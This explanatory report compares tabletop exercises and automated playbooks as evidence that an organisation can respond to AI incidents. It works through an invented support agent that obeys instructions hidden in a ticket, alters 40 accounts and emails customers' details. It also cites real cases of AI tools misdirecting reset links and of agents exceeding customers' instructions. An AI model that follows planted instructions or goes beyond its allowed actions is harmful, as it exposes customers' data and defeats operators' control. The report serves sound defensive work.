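# Incident response for AI systems: tabletop exercises, automated playbooks and what each should count for in assurance

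## What responding to an AI incident involves, and what it means to test the response

Incident response is the work of detecting a failure in a computer system or an attack on it, stopping the problem from spreading, repairing the system and telling the people who need to know. Organisations that build or run AI systems have to do this for AI incidents, which are events where an AI system causes or threatens harm through attack, malfunction or misuse. They also have to convince customers, auditors and regulators that they could do it, usually before any serious incident has tested their response.

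Organizations commonly use two methods to show that they are ready to respond to an incident. One is the tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which staff say how they would respond to an imagined scenario. The other is the automated playbook, a response procedure written so that software can run some or all of its steps. People disagree about what each should count for. One view is that the tabletop exercise should be required, another is that readiness now consists of automation, and a third is that automation should count as extra evidence under the existing requirement without being compulsory. The choice among these views depends on what a response consists of and which parts of it each method examines.

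### An invented case

Suppose a company that sells subscriptions online runs a support agent, meaning a language model that handles customers' tickets using four software tools. These let it read tickets, look up accounts, change the contact details on an account and send email from the company's address.

The company saves every version of the agent's configuration: the model version, the standing instructions and the tool permissions. In version 14, the last good one, the agent could only propose changes to contact details, which a member of staff had to approve. Version 15 went live on a Monday afternoon and let the agent make these changes itself.

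At 02:10 on the Tuesday, a ticket arrives containing a passage disguised as a note from the billing team, with instructions to replace the email addresses on a list of accounts. The agent follows them. Security specialists call this prompt injection, where a model follows instructions in text it should only have read. By 02:31 the agent has altered 40 accounts and sent each new address a confirmation containing the customer's name and recent orders. Nobody notices until 08:40, when a customer phones because she cannot log in.

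The company keeps logs of every prompt, output and tool call for 30 days, with the time, the account and the old and new values of any field that changed. But all the tool calls run under one shared service account, so tracing a change back to a ticket means matching timestamps. One platform engineer is on call overnight and can withdraw a tool or restore an earlier configuration. Only the head of support may take the agent offline, and the engineer can phone them at any hour. The company's privacy lawyer decides whether to notify customers and regulators, but she is not on the on-call rota.

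### The stages of a response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the usual American reference on incident response. Its security guidance is written for federal agencies, but many other organisations also follow it. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a circular model from 2012 that ran from preparation through detection and analysis to containment, eradication and recovery, and then to a review that fed back into preparation. That model suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the new edition spreads the work over the six "Functions" of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation,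 most of which an organisation would need anyway. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Lessons go back into all six as soon as anyone learns them.

NIST has begun to apply the same Functions to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft released for comment. NIST held working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and lists its status as "Reviewing Comments" on the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The AI-specific advice below is therefore provisional, unlike the general advice.

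Detection starts with monitoring and ends when someone declares an incident because events meet criteria the organisation set beforehand. Megas and colleagues add that AI systems can create data and run their own code, so organisations need new monitoring to track their actions. For the support agent, a workable rule would raise an alert when one ticket leads to more than three changes of contact details. The company had no such rule, and a customer detected the incident.

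A real case went on much longer, for about six weeks. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. The tool sent password-reset links to email addresses unconnected to the accounts, and outsiders used the links to get in. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) says the incident began on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May and affected 20,225 people. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that security researchers flagged the takeovers publicly on X. Meta did not explain in its letter whether its own monitoring or somebody else's warning came first.

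Containment means keeping an incident from getting bigger. The engineer in the invented case would withdraw the contact-details tool and leave the agent answering questions. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Playbook Breaks* that every organisation should be able to do this, cutting an agent off from one connected system within minutes and without redeploying the whole application. An organisation that can't must either let the incident continue or take the service down. Meta took its whole support tool down on the day it identified the exploitation, and cancelled every outstanding reset link. Containment may also have to last for some time, because it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, as Andrea Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American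 intelligence agencies, recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan, written before deployment, that sets out what to do with the system during those weeks.

Rollback is the return of a model, prompt, configuration or data store to an earlier version. Nelson and colleagues give it no separate heading, but it belongs under Recover, next to restoring systems from clean backups. They recommend checking any backup for signs of compromise before using it. The support agent is an easy case because the fault lay in a permission that restoring version 14 removes. Megas and colleagues describe measures ranging from restoring data or changing credentials, through returning to older software, to completely retraining the model. If someone had corrupted the agent's training data a year ago, there might be no clean version to restore. Megas and colleagues also advise organisations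 to define in advance what should trigger a rollback and to keep testing old models, because a version that worked well when it was saved may perform worse on current data.

Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" for adding resources or time and "elevation" for bringing in higher management, though most people call both escalation. In everyday use, escalation means passing a decision or a notice to someone with more authority, inside or outside the organisation, and this is the part that matters most for AI incidents. The engineer can withdraw a tool on his own authority but has to wake the head of support to shut the agent down. Somebody then has to tell the lawyer that 40 customers' details have gone to strangers. Meta's lawyers wrote to Nebraska five days after the discovery, and its Maine entry gives 19 June as the date of notice to consumers.

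### How AI incidents differ from ordinary ones

Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from a 2014 federal statute. It covers an occurrence that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or one that breaks, or threatens to break, the law or the organisation's security rules. The support agent case clearly meets this definition because someone planted the instructions, but much AI harm does not fit it well. A model that turns down qualified applicants may have every permission it needs and break no security rule. Brennen therefore defines an AI incident by the system's behaviour, as an event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour causes actual or potential harm to people or property, whether or not anyone intended it.

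Past incidents support the wider definition. In 2021 In-Q-Tel analysed 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional, with no attacker involved. Brennen lists unauthorised decisions, discrimination, drifting data and user error among the kinds of unintentional failure. The 95% figure is poor evidence for the share of attacks in 2026, because it covers only incidents reported in the public media, and journalists are more likely to hear of a biased algorithm than of a quietly stolen model. The data also end before companies gave language models tools and let them act, which is what makes planting instructions worthwhile for attackers.

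A response plan triggered only by an intruder will miss some incidents. EconoTimes reported that AI agents had reached accounts at major American banks and that some appeared to go beyond what customers had asked (*Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions*, 2026). The customers had generally granted the agents access and supplied the login details, so security teams had no stolen password to look for.

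Another difference is that a language model may give different outputs for the same input. In ordinary incident response, an investigator repeats the input to reproduce the fault, repairs it, then repeats the input to check that the fault has gone. Microsoft argues in its security blog post *Incident response for AI* that AI breaks this routine, and recommends watching the system for a period after each stage of a repair because a single clean run proves little. Meghnagi and colleagues say that a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, so investigators have to reconstruct events from records. They want organisations to keep, at a minimum, prompts, outputs, tool calls, document search queries, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. The company in the invented case can't reliably record that identity because it uses a shared service account.

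The variation affects some parts of a response more than others. Withdrawing a permission is ordinary access control and should work the same way each time. It is much harder to be sure that a detection rule will catch the next attack, or that rewritten instructions have stopped the agent from obeying strangers.

Finally, restoring a model does not undo what an agent has already done with its tools, so a company that measures its readiness by how fast it can restore a model is measuring only part of the recovery. After the engineer restores version 14, the 40 accounts still have the wrong addresses. Staff can correct these using the old values in the logs, but they cannot recall the 40 emails. Meta also had to stop the failure and repair its effects separately. It disabled the tool to prevent further access, but to recover the accounts it had to put every potentially affected one behind a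 compulsory security check and tell users to reset their passwords. The cause was different in Meta's case. Meta attributes the failure to a bug in a separate piece of code that should have compared the email addresses, and maintains that the AI tool worked as intended.

### Tests, training and exercises

People in the field use "testing the response" for several quite different activities. NIST distinguished them in its *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (SP 800-84; Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), and Nelson and colleagues still refer readers to it.

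In this vocabulary, a test uses quantifiable measures to check that a system or component works in the operating environment the plan assumes, under conditions as close to live as the organisation can manage. Cutting the power to a system is one example. Timing a call tree, in which each person telephones the next, is another, although much of the time recorded is spent waiting for people to answer, which suggests that tests do not measure systems alone. Training teaches people their roles under a plan and the skills those roles need. An exercise simulates an emergency to find out whether the plan works. A tabletop exercise uses no equipment. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment. Grance and colleagues acknowledge that many people use "test" and "exercise" interchangeably, and they recommend a programme that combines all three activities, usually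 with training first and tests last.

In a tabletop exercise on the support-agent case, the engineer, the head of support and the lawyer would meet and each say what they would do at 08:40. This could well expose the gap in the rota, but it would not show that withdrawing the contact-details tool stops the agent, because nobody withdraws the tool during the exercise.

Suppose the company writes an automated playbook that withdraws the tool after the third change from one ticket. To test whether the software works, the company could plant a harmless instruction in a copy of the live system, count the accounts that change before the tool stops responding, and compare the count with the limit of three. Because the agent may follow the instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, the testers would have to repeat the trial many times or trigger the tool calls directly. Even a perfect result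 would not make the lawyer easier to reach. A functional exercise would cover some of what falls between a tabletop exercise and a software test, such as whether a tired engineer can find version 14 at three in the morning.

When Grance and colleagues wrote, NIST required federal agencies to conduct "exercises or tests" of their incident response capabilities at least once a year. Read literally, this allowed an agency to comply by holding only discussion exercises.

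### The vocabulary of requirements

In standards, a control is a stated safeguard that an organisation must have and an assessor can check, such as the company's ability to return its support agent to an approved configuration. A control enhancement strengthens an existing control, and the assessor judges it under that control. For example, an enhancement could require software to complete the return within five minutes of an alert.

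Text in a standard is normative if an organisation must follow it to conform, and informative if it only advises. Advice also varies in strength. Nelson and colleagues class automatic containment as a "consideration", something an organisation should consider doing. They class letting staff choose and carry out containment by hand, instead of or alongside automatic containment, as a "recommendation", something it should do.

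Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a safeguard does what its owner claims. Automation that supports a control is supplementary if the organisation would still meet the control without it. For example, a script that restores version 14 sooner than the engineer could is supplementary as long as the engineer can still restore it by hand. If the company drops the overnight engineer and relies on the script, the control depends on the script working.

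## The case for the tabletop exercise as the required test

People who want the tabletop exercise to be the required test argue that a response can stall even when the software works, because nobody knows who may act or because the person who may act lacks the facts. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu gives the example of an intruder who uses stolen login details to try to reach a system that supports an essential service. The security team spots the activity, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. The manager responsible for the service wants to know what disabling it would interrupt. Meanwhile, a federal partner receives a warning without the technical evidence it needs to act.

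In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, similarly advises organisations to handle AI incidents with the "muscle memory" they have from earlier crises: the same leadership team, the same way of choosing a crisis commander, and the same routes for passing on news and calling in outside suppliers. He would add an AI procedure to the existing response plan, because a separate one could burden and confuse a large company. If readiness is largely a set of shared habits, people have to practise it.

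Tabletop exercises also cost little, since a discussion needs only a room, a scenario and a few hours. Grance and colleagues call them "cost-effective" and say they usually last two to eight hours. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes templates for the invitation, scenario manual, slides and final report, so a small organisation doesn't have to design an exercise from scratch. A requirement to run automated containment would be much harder for a company with one platform engineer to meet.

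Organisations can more easily find time for the discussion in a tabletop exercise than for the preparation. A three-hour discussion among six people takes 18 hours of staff time. But CISA sets out 14 steps, including four planning meetings, and assumes that work starts at least three months before the exercise. Grance and colleagues think a month is enough for a simple exercise. A small company would probably combine most of the meetings, and CISA allows it to combine the first two.

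Hsu puts the tabletop first, to clarify responsibilities, and wants hands-on exercises afterwards to test the agreed response. Grance and colleagues also expect further testing, since their sample debrief asks participants whether the session helped prepare them for "follow-on testing". The position is therefore best read as making the tabletop the minimum requirement, the one exercise an organisation should do if it must do only one.

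### How an exercise runs

Planning starts with the scope, which depends on who will attend. Grance and colleagues recommend separate exercises at first for senior managers and operational staff, because managers need questions about decisions and oversight while operational staff need questions about procedures. A combined exercise then tests whether the two groups can work together. The objectives are to find out whether the plan's content is usable and whether it correctly describes people's roles and who depends on whom. Grance and colleagues accept that some organisations will also hold an exercise to meet a requirement.

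The participants are the people with roles in the plan, and the organisation may have to make attendance compulsory. CISA says that players must have the authority to speak for the part of the organisation they represent. A stand-in who answers "I'd have to ask my manager" leaves the question unanswered. CISA also says that the people who plan an exercise should not play in it. This is awkward for a small company, where the engineer best able to write a realistic scenario about the AI system is also the one who would have to respond to a real incident.

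A facilitator leads the discussion and a data collector takes notes. Both should know the plan thoroughly and have read the results of earlier exercises. The planners write the evaluation criteria in advance so that the data collector knows what to listen for. The scenario should usually be short. Grance and colleagues warn that participants tend to spend their time dissecting a long one.

During the discussion the facilitator introduces new information, which practitioners call "injects". In CISA's version these are situation updates, which the facilitator may give to a single player, who then says what they would do. Grance and colleagues associate a full schedule of timed messages with functional exercises, but they also let a tabletop facilitator change the scenario as it goes along. Their sample morning agenda allots 45 minutes to the welcome and briefing, an hour and three-quarters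 to the scenario, and half an hour to a debrief in which people say what went well, where they need training and how the plan should change. They suggest seating participants away from their own teammates.

After the exercise, somebody writes an after-action report containing the background, observations and recommendations. Grance and colleagues say only that the person in charge of the plan "might assign action items" and should update the plan "if appropriate". The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), produced by an industry project under the standards body OASIS, is firmer. It asks organisations to give each action that comes out of a real incident an owner and a deadline, and to track it until it is closed. The same rule would suit exercises, since discussing a gap without fixing it leaves it as dangerous as before.

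### The support agent as a tabletop

The subscription company from the invented case could run this exercise in a morning. The players are the platform engineer, the head of support, the privacy lawyer, a support desk team leader and someone from communications. The facilitator reads out the scenario: version 15 of the support agent went live yesterday afternoon, it can change customers' contact details without approval, and it is now 02:20 on Tuesday. The facilitator then gives the players four updates.

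The first concerns detection. In the past ten minutes, the agent has changed the email addresses on about 20 accounts while handling one ticket. The facilitator asks who in the company knows this and how they know. A good answer names a particular alert, the person who receives it, the first record that person would open, and who can declare an incident. At this company, nobody knows about the changes. The group might then agree to add the missing alert for changes to contact details, which would be a useful result.

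The exercise still wouldn't prove that the alert fires. The shared service account is a specific reason for doubt, since software can't reliably count changes per ticket until someone alters the logging. Five sensible people could agree on the rule and write it down without noticing this problem.

The facilitator moves the clock to 08:40 for containment. A customer is on the phone, 40 accounts have new addresses, and another ticket with the same disguised note is waiting in the queue. The facilitator asks what the company switches off, and on whose authority. The engineer should answer that he withdraws the contact-details tool immediately, without asking anyone, and then phones the head of support about taking the whole agent offline. A better answer would add that the agent can still look up accounts and send email without that tool, so the next note could cause it to email customers' details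 to a stranger. Someone should also propose saving the evidence first. Hengesbaugh suggests asking how the organisation would preserve prompts, outputs, session context, agent memory and tool-call history before they disappear.

Authority can reasonably be assigned in more than one way, and the exercise gives the company a chance to choose. In the sample table of roles from the Coalition for Secure AI, an engineer takes the model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal team gives its views. The subscription company has no incident commander and leaves the lawyer out. The discussion can't establish that the off switch works, because a session that has already begun may keep its old permissions after the engineer withdraws the tool in the settings.

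To test rollback, the facilitator announces at 09:15 that the supplier has retired the model version named in version 14 of the configuration. The players must decide what the company returns to, who approves it, and what happens to the 40 accounts. Good players treat fixing the agent and repairing the accounts as separate tasks. They might choose version 15 with the new permission removed, name the person who signs it off, and have the support desk restore the old addresses from the logs. The team leader should also point out that staff would again have to approve every change, on a morning when 40 customers are trying to get into their accounts.

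The exercise doesn't show whether the saved configuration loads, whether the agent then behaves as it used to, or whether the logs hold an old address for every account. These are easy to check. Grance and colleagues list restoring a backup among the routine jobs that can double as a test, and they prefer testing this way because it is more efficient and less likely to disrupt operations.

The last update tests escalation. At 10:00 a reporter emails to ask about the hijacked accounts, and the facilitator tells the lawyer that she is on a flight until mid-afternoon and must stay silent. (One of Grance and colleagues' sample questions similarly asks how a plan would have run if a fire had injured critical staff.) The facilitator asks the others who now decides whether to notify customers and regulators, and what facts that person needs. A good answer names a deputy with written authority and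 lists the facts: which customers were affected, what the emails disclosed, and where the customers live. Location matters because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, every American state has its own breach notification law and the European Union has several separate regimes. At this company, the group probably won't have an answer ready. If they appoint a deputy, the exercise still hasn't shown that the deputy answers the phone at night, or that anyone can produce the list of customers in time.

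A failure in a tabletop exercise is strong evidence of a real gap. If the people responsible can't say who may notify a regulator when they are sitting together with the plan in front of them, they are unlikely to manage it alone at three in the morning. A good performance is weaker evidence, because the conditions are much easier than in an incident. CISA describes the setting as "stress-free" and encourages players to take their time. The exercise also shows much more about who decides than about whether equipment works. Its supporters can accept these limits, because they argue that responses fail at the decisions.

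### What an assessor should be able to read afterwards

If the exercise is to count as a required test, someone who wasn't in the room has to be able to judge it. A certificate saying that the company held a tabletop in November is almost worthless for this purpose. The record for the support-agent exercise might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and versions | 12 November 2026, three hours; agent version 15; response plan dated 1 October |
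| Scenario and scope | Instructions hidden in a ticket, with four updates; discussion only, no live system; model supplier not involved |
| Roles present | Platform engineer, head of support, privacy lawyer, support team leader, communications; relief engineer absent |
| Decisions | Engineer may withdraw any tool without asking; head of support decides on full shutdown after calling the lawyer |
| Gaps | No alert on account changes; logs don't tie changes to tickets; nobody covers for the lawyer |
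| Owners and deadlines | Lawyer names a deputy by 19 November; engineer adds ticket numbers to the logs by 30 November, then builds the alert by 11 December |
| Closure | Deputy answered an unannounced call at 22:00 on 24 November; logging change in place, awaiting a trial; alert still open |

The closure entries matter most. Hsu points out in her FedScoop commentary that closing a repair ticket shows that someone completed an action, not that the defence improved. She wants teams to repeat the relevant test after a technical fix and, where the approval process was unclear, to use the next exercise to confirm that responders can reach someone with the authority to act. In the table, the single phone call at 22:00 is a small test that supports "we appointed a deputy" with evidence.

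Hsu also wants reports to state which systems the exercise covered, when it took place, what it left out and how long decisions took. In a tabletop, the time a group spends discussing a shutdown is a poor guide to how long the shutdown would take, so a record should give decision times only where someone actually did something, such as making the call. Participants' opinions of themselves should count for even less. On the evaluation form that Grance and colleagues provide, people circle a point between "Not Prepared" and "Extremely Prepared", which is useful to a trainer but nearly useless to an assessor.

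A more serious problem is that a tabletop has no pass mark. CISA tells planners that the group need not get through every item for the exercise to succeed. That is sensible for learning, because people who fear a bad grade will hide what they don't know. But once the exercise counts towards conformity, the organisation has a reason to choose an easy scenario and report that it went well. An assessor could reduce the problem by judging the record on whether the people with authority attended, whether each decision has a named owner, and whether the gaps from last time are still open. A company would then lose nothing by finding a gap, and the assessor would have reason to question a record that showed none.

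Records also go out of date. The Coalition for Secure AI advises holding tabletop exercises every quarter, rotating the scenarios, including people from different functions and writing down the lessons. NIST's 2006 minimum for federal agencies was one exercise a year. Yet even an exercise held at the subscription company on the Friday before its incident would have covered an agent that needed a person's approval for every change. Grance and colleagues recommend exercises after changes to the organisation or the plan, as well as at intervals. For AI systems, a significant new permission seems a good enough reason for a short one.

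The Coalition recommends technical drills and full-team simulations as well as the quarterly tabletop discussion. The drills test containment procedures, validate recovery and measure response times. The simulations test communication channels and give the team practice at regulatory notifications. An organisation that adopted only the quarterly tabletop would leave out the parts of the advice that check whether its response procedures work.

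### Exercises on AI incidents so far

In June 2024, the American government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA's press release, more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the National Security Agency. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, ran the session, which simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

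CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists objectives that are mostly about relations between organisations. CISA wanted to explore what organisations could share about an incident, examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, find weaknesses in government and industry response plans, and assess what each side needed from the other. Clayton Romans, a JCDC official, told CyberScoop that part of the work was "establishing the lexicon" with companies new to the field, since an incident might mean an attack on an AI system or an AI-created threat to another system.

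The exercise also fed into the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, which was intended as a guide for government and industry on coordinating a response, not as an automated playbook. CISA planned a second exercise for later in 2024 with critical infrastructure operators who were building AI into their systems, and used it to test a draft of the playbook. This is a good use of a tabletop exercise because people reading a draft tend to accept an instruction such as "notify the relevant partner", and are more likely to notice that it is too vague when a facilitator asks them which partner and at what number.

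These sessions tested whether organisations could talk to each other, and no participant had to show that it could detect or contain anything on its own systems. Even the time for talking was limited. Four hours shared among 50 people is less than five minutes each if they held a single conversation, and CISA recommends the single-group format for 25 to 30 players. In the press release, the companies praise the collaboration but mention no faults that the exercise exposed. CISA's page on the series likewise lists aims but no findings, so it is better evidence that companies will attend such an exercise than that they learn from it.

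In *Thoughts*, a security practitioner who writes as josephtlucas said the exercise was valuable and well run, and that he wanted more of them. But he found "information sharing" too broad a problem to work on, because a cloud provider and a security vendor hold different data and run different risks, and members of one group may be each other's customers or competitors. He suspected that organisations may hold back because they judge the risks of sharing to be greater than the benefits, rather than because they lack channels for it. A tabletop can bring that sort of judgement into the open, which an automated playbook cannot do. However, a four-hour conversation does not measure the time needed to detect, contain and recover from an incident, and he argued that the real gains in security come from detection and from cutting that time.

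Governments continue to use tabletop exercises. In October 2026, G7 finance ministers approved "tabletop" drills on frontier AI, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026). In these drills, attackers use AI against banks. The drills test whether authorities in several countries can coordinate much more than whether a bank could withdraw a tool from its own AI agent.

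Curi (2026) reported on 9 October, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, to cut off banking, internet access or even power and water, and the public and politicians to turn on the industry afterwards. The planning includes probing worst-case scenarios, but Curi says it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can shape the laws that would follow. Anthropic declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams hold "preparedness exercises" to discuss a range of scenarios, which the company does not treat as inevitable.

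The exercise Curi describes is weak evidence of readiness to respond to an AI incident, because it starts after containment has failed and deals mainly with legislation. It is still reasonable for executives to practise the decisions they would have to make in the days after a disaster. OpenAI's own exercises may well cover detection and shutdown too, but the spokesperson's statement gives no scenarios, participants or corrections. An assessor would need all three before giving the company credit for those exercises.

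## The case for automated playbooks

In the invented case, the support agent changed 40 accounts between 02:10 and 02:31, roughly one every half minute. A tabletop exercise can settle who should withdraw the agent's contact-details tool, but that person still has to wake up and log in. Suppose an alert had gone off after the third change, at about 02:12, and the engineer had needed 15 minutes to reach the right setting. By then the agent would have changed about 32 accounts. Software that withdrew the tool as soon as the alert went off could have stopped the agent after three or four.

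The main argument for automated playbooks is that agents act faster than people can meet to discuss a response. Microsoft makes a similar point about models that produce text, warning that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one.

Supporters also say playbooks make responses more consistent. According to Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel*, guidance for users of its security monitoring product, analysts who have no playbook for AI incidents improvise, so their steps vary from one incident to the next. They often need to take unfamiliar steps, such as revoking an AI agent's credentials or retrieving its full history of prompts and responses. Microsoft wants organisations to build these playbooks before an AI system goes live.

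Software can also record when each step began and whether it worked. An assessor can compare those times with a set limit and with last month's run, which is much harder with a tabletop discussion.

Microsoft is a leading seller of this automation, but it doesn't conclude that automation should replace exercises. Its *Incident response readiness for AI systems* also recommends at least one tabletop exercise a year on an AI scenario. The view that readiness now consists of automation therefore goes further than Microsoft's.

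### How CACAO describes a response

An automated playbook can be a script that only the engineer who wrote it understands. OASIS Open's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a specification from November 2023, defines a common format so that one organisation can write a playbook and another can read or run it. A CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) playbook is a text file in JSON, a widely used format for structured data. It contains a description of the playbook and a workflow of linked steps.

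OASIS Open lists eight types of playbook: attack (for testing an organisation's own defences), detection, engagement (for deceiving an intruder), investigation, mitigation, notification, prevention and remediation. A single playbook can have several types. Mitigation limits the harm until a proper repair is possible. Remediation returns the system to normal, after which the organisation usually reverses the mitigation. For the support agent, withdrawing the contact-details tool is mitigation and restoring version 14 is remediation.

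Every workflow has a start step, an end step and at least one step that does some work. The main kinds of step are these:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Action | A person or a piece of software carries out one or more commands |
| If | The workflow takes one of two routes, depending on whether a condition is true |
| While | Some steps repeat for as long as a condition stays true |
| Switch | The workflow takes one of several routes, depending on a value |
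| Parallel | Several branches run at once, and the workflow waits for all of them |

There is also a step that runs another playbook, much as a computer program calls a function.

Each action step names an "agent", CACAO's term for whoever or whatever carries out the step's commands (unrelated to AI agents). A command can be a script, a request to a web service or a "manual" command, which is an instruction for a person to follow. A valid playbook can consist entirely of manual commands, so an assessor can't conclude that any of a company's response is automatic just because it has CACAO playbooks.

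A step can have a time limit, and it can lead to one step if it succeeds and another if it fails. Authors have to set these limits with care when a person is involved. In one of OASIS Open's examples, someone has 60 seconds to disconnect several machines from the network before the workflow treats the step as a failure, which is too little time for an engineer who is asleep.

OASIS Open lets each implementation define success. Software might mark a tool's withdrawal as successful once the settings page accepts the change, so a careful playbook author adds a step that checks whether running sessions can still use the tool.

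Under CACAO's versioning rules, a playbook keeps the same identifier throughout its life, and each new version has a new timestamp. Only the creator may issue new versions or revoke the playbook, and revocation is permanent. Anyone who adapts somebody else's playbook must give the result a new identifier.

A playbook's creator can also sign it digitally. The signing software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. An assessor can therefore link a test result to the exact text the company tested.

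A signature does not fully protect a playbook that calls a second playbook without naming a version, because the software may use the latest version it has. The second playbook's creator could then change what the signed one does without touching the signed file. Authors can prevent this by naming the version, and an assessor should check that they did.

### The Coalition's prompt-injection sample

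The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) includes six sample playbooks in its incident response framework. They cover prompt injection, poisoned training data, two kinds of attack on an agent's memory, poisoned search results and stolen cloud credentials. *Defending AI Systems* (2025), the CoSAI blog post that introduced the framework, describes the samples as "Ready-to-Use" and "immediately usable" by security teams.

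The prompt-injection sample begins with a scan. Software looks through user inputs, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If it finds nothing, the playbook ends. If it finds an injection, the next step depends on where the text came from:

- For text in a user's input, the software suspends the session and asks a person to review the prompts.
- For text in retrieved web content, it applies stricter checks to the document, ranks it lower or removes the content.
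- For text in the agent's own configuration, it takes the agent offline and starts a security review.

All three routes then trigger an alert to the security operations centre (the team that monitors an organisation's systems) and an entry in the incident log.

The sample would be a poor fit for the support agent because it handles user input and retrieved content differently, and the malicious ticket is both. It is user input because a customer sent it, and retrieved content because the agent fetched it with a tool. The software stops the session if it treats the ticket as user input. If it treats the ticket as retrieved content, it filters the ticket but leaves the agent running with all its tools, even though the model may already have read the ticket's instructions.

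The scan may also miss an attack that is written as a polite note from the billing team and doesn't resemble any known template. The agent's actions are a better signal, because an honest customer has little reason to ask for changes to three other people's accounts.

The sample has no step for revoking credentials, restoring a configuration or finding the affected accounts, and nothing about when normal service may resume. CoSAI's post says every playbook includes recovery procedures, but this one has none. The memory-injection sample is more complete. Its response isolates the session and cuts off access to the poisoned part of the agent's memory. People or software then analyse the suspicious entries, delete or relabel them, and reset the agent if the attack has affected its planning.

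### Checking the samples against the specification

The prompt-injection and memory-injection samples both depart from CACAO 2.0 in ways that affect whether software can run them.

| In both samples | In CACAO 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Steps of type "decision" | Forbidden: the list of step types is closed, and the nearest equivalents are "if-condition" and "switch-condition" |
| Playbook type "incident-response" | Not listed, but authors may add types |
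| "next_step" links one step to the next | The links are "on_completion", or "on_success" and "on_failure" |
| Action steps with no commands and no named executor | Both required |
| No specification version | Required |
| Readable names as identifiers | Required form is an object type followed by a long unique code |

The Coalition for Secure AI's own framework also doesn't list "decision" as a step type or "incident-response" as a playbook type. The unlisted playbook type does little harm, although someone searching a library for mitigation playbooks wouldn't find these two. The readable names are also a minor fault, since OASIS Open says its own published examples often use simple identifiers to help human readers.

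The "decision" steps and the missing commands are serious problems. Software that enforces the specification should reject both files. More tolerant software might load them, but it would find nothing to execute. Renaming the "decision" steps wouldn't supply the missing commands. A step such as "Quarantine User Session" has an English description but no command, so each company would still have to write the code that quarantines the session.

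The other three response samples have the same faults. Only the sample for detecting poisoned training data uses permitted step types and contains real commands, but it also doesn't name who or what should execute them. The errors are a little surprising because both documents come from OASIS.

The samples are still useful as outlines. OASIS Open expects most shared playbooks to need changes before they run in another organisation, and accepts that authors write some of them as general descriptions. But a company that downloads the samples has a plan for people to follow, so an assessor should give no credit for automation until the company has added the commands and shown a successful run.

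### A playbook for the support agent

Before it could automate its response, the subscription company would need ticket numbers in its logs, which the engineer agreed to add after the tabletop exercise. It would also need separate credentials for each tool. The tools share a service account, and revoking that account's credentials would take the whole agent offline, which only the head of support may do.

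With those changes in place, a corrected playbook might look like this:

```
PLAYBOOK: Support agent changes too many accounts
TYPES: mitigation, remediation, notification
START WHEN: one ticket has led to 3 changes of contact details

1. SAVE EVIDENCE (limit: 2 seconds)
   Copy the session's context, memory and recent tool calls.
   Copy the ticket and the live configuration number.
   If the copy fails or time runs out, record that and continue.

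2. QUARANTINE THE SESSION
   Suspend the session without deleting it.
   Hold any waiting ticket that contains the same passage.

3. REVOKE TOOL CREDENTIALS
   Cancel the credentials for changing contact details
   and for sending email.
   Try to use each cancelled credential on a dummy account.
   If either still works, page the head of support
   to decide on a full shutdown.

4. PAGE A PERSON
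   Send the engineer the ticket, the steps taken and any failures.
   If the engineer doesn't answer in 5 minutes,
   page the head of support.

5. RESTORE THE CONFIGURATION
   Load version 14, but leave the credentials cancelled.
   Check the live version number and run 10 saved test tickets.
   If a check fails, return to version 15 without the two tools
   and tell the engineer.

6. LIST AFFECTED ACCOUNTS
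   For every change since version 15 went live, list the account,
   ticket, time, old address and new address.
   List every email the agent sent to a new address.
   Send both lists to the engineer, the head of support
   and the privacy lawyer or her deputy.

7. REOPEN ONLY WHEN (a person confirms each condition)
   Staff have corrected the affected accounts.
   The system refuses a direct attempt at an unapproved change.
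   The agent has handled 50 variants of the malicious ticket
   without trying to change another customer's account.
   The head of support has approved new credentials.
   Then watch for 7 days, with the alert set to 2 changes.
```

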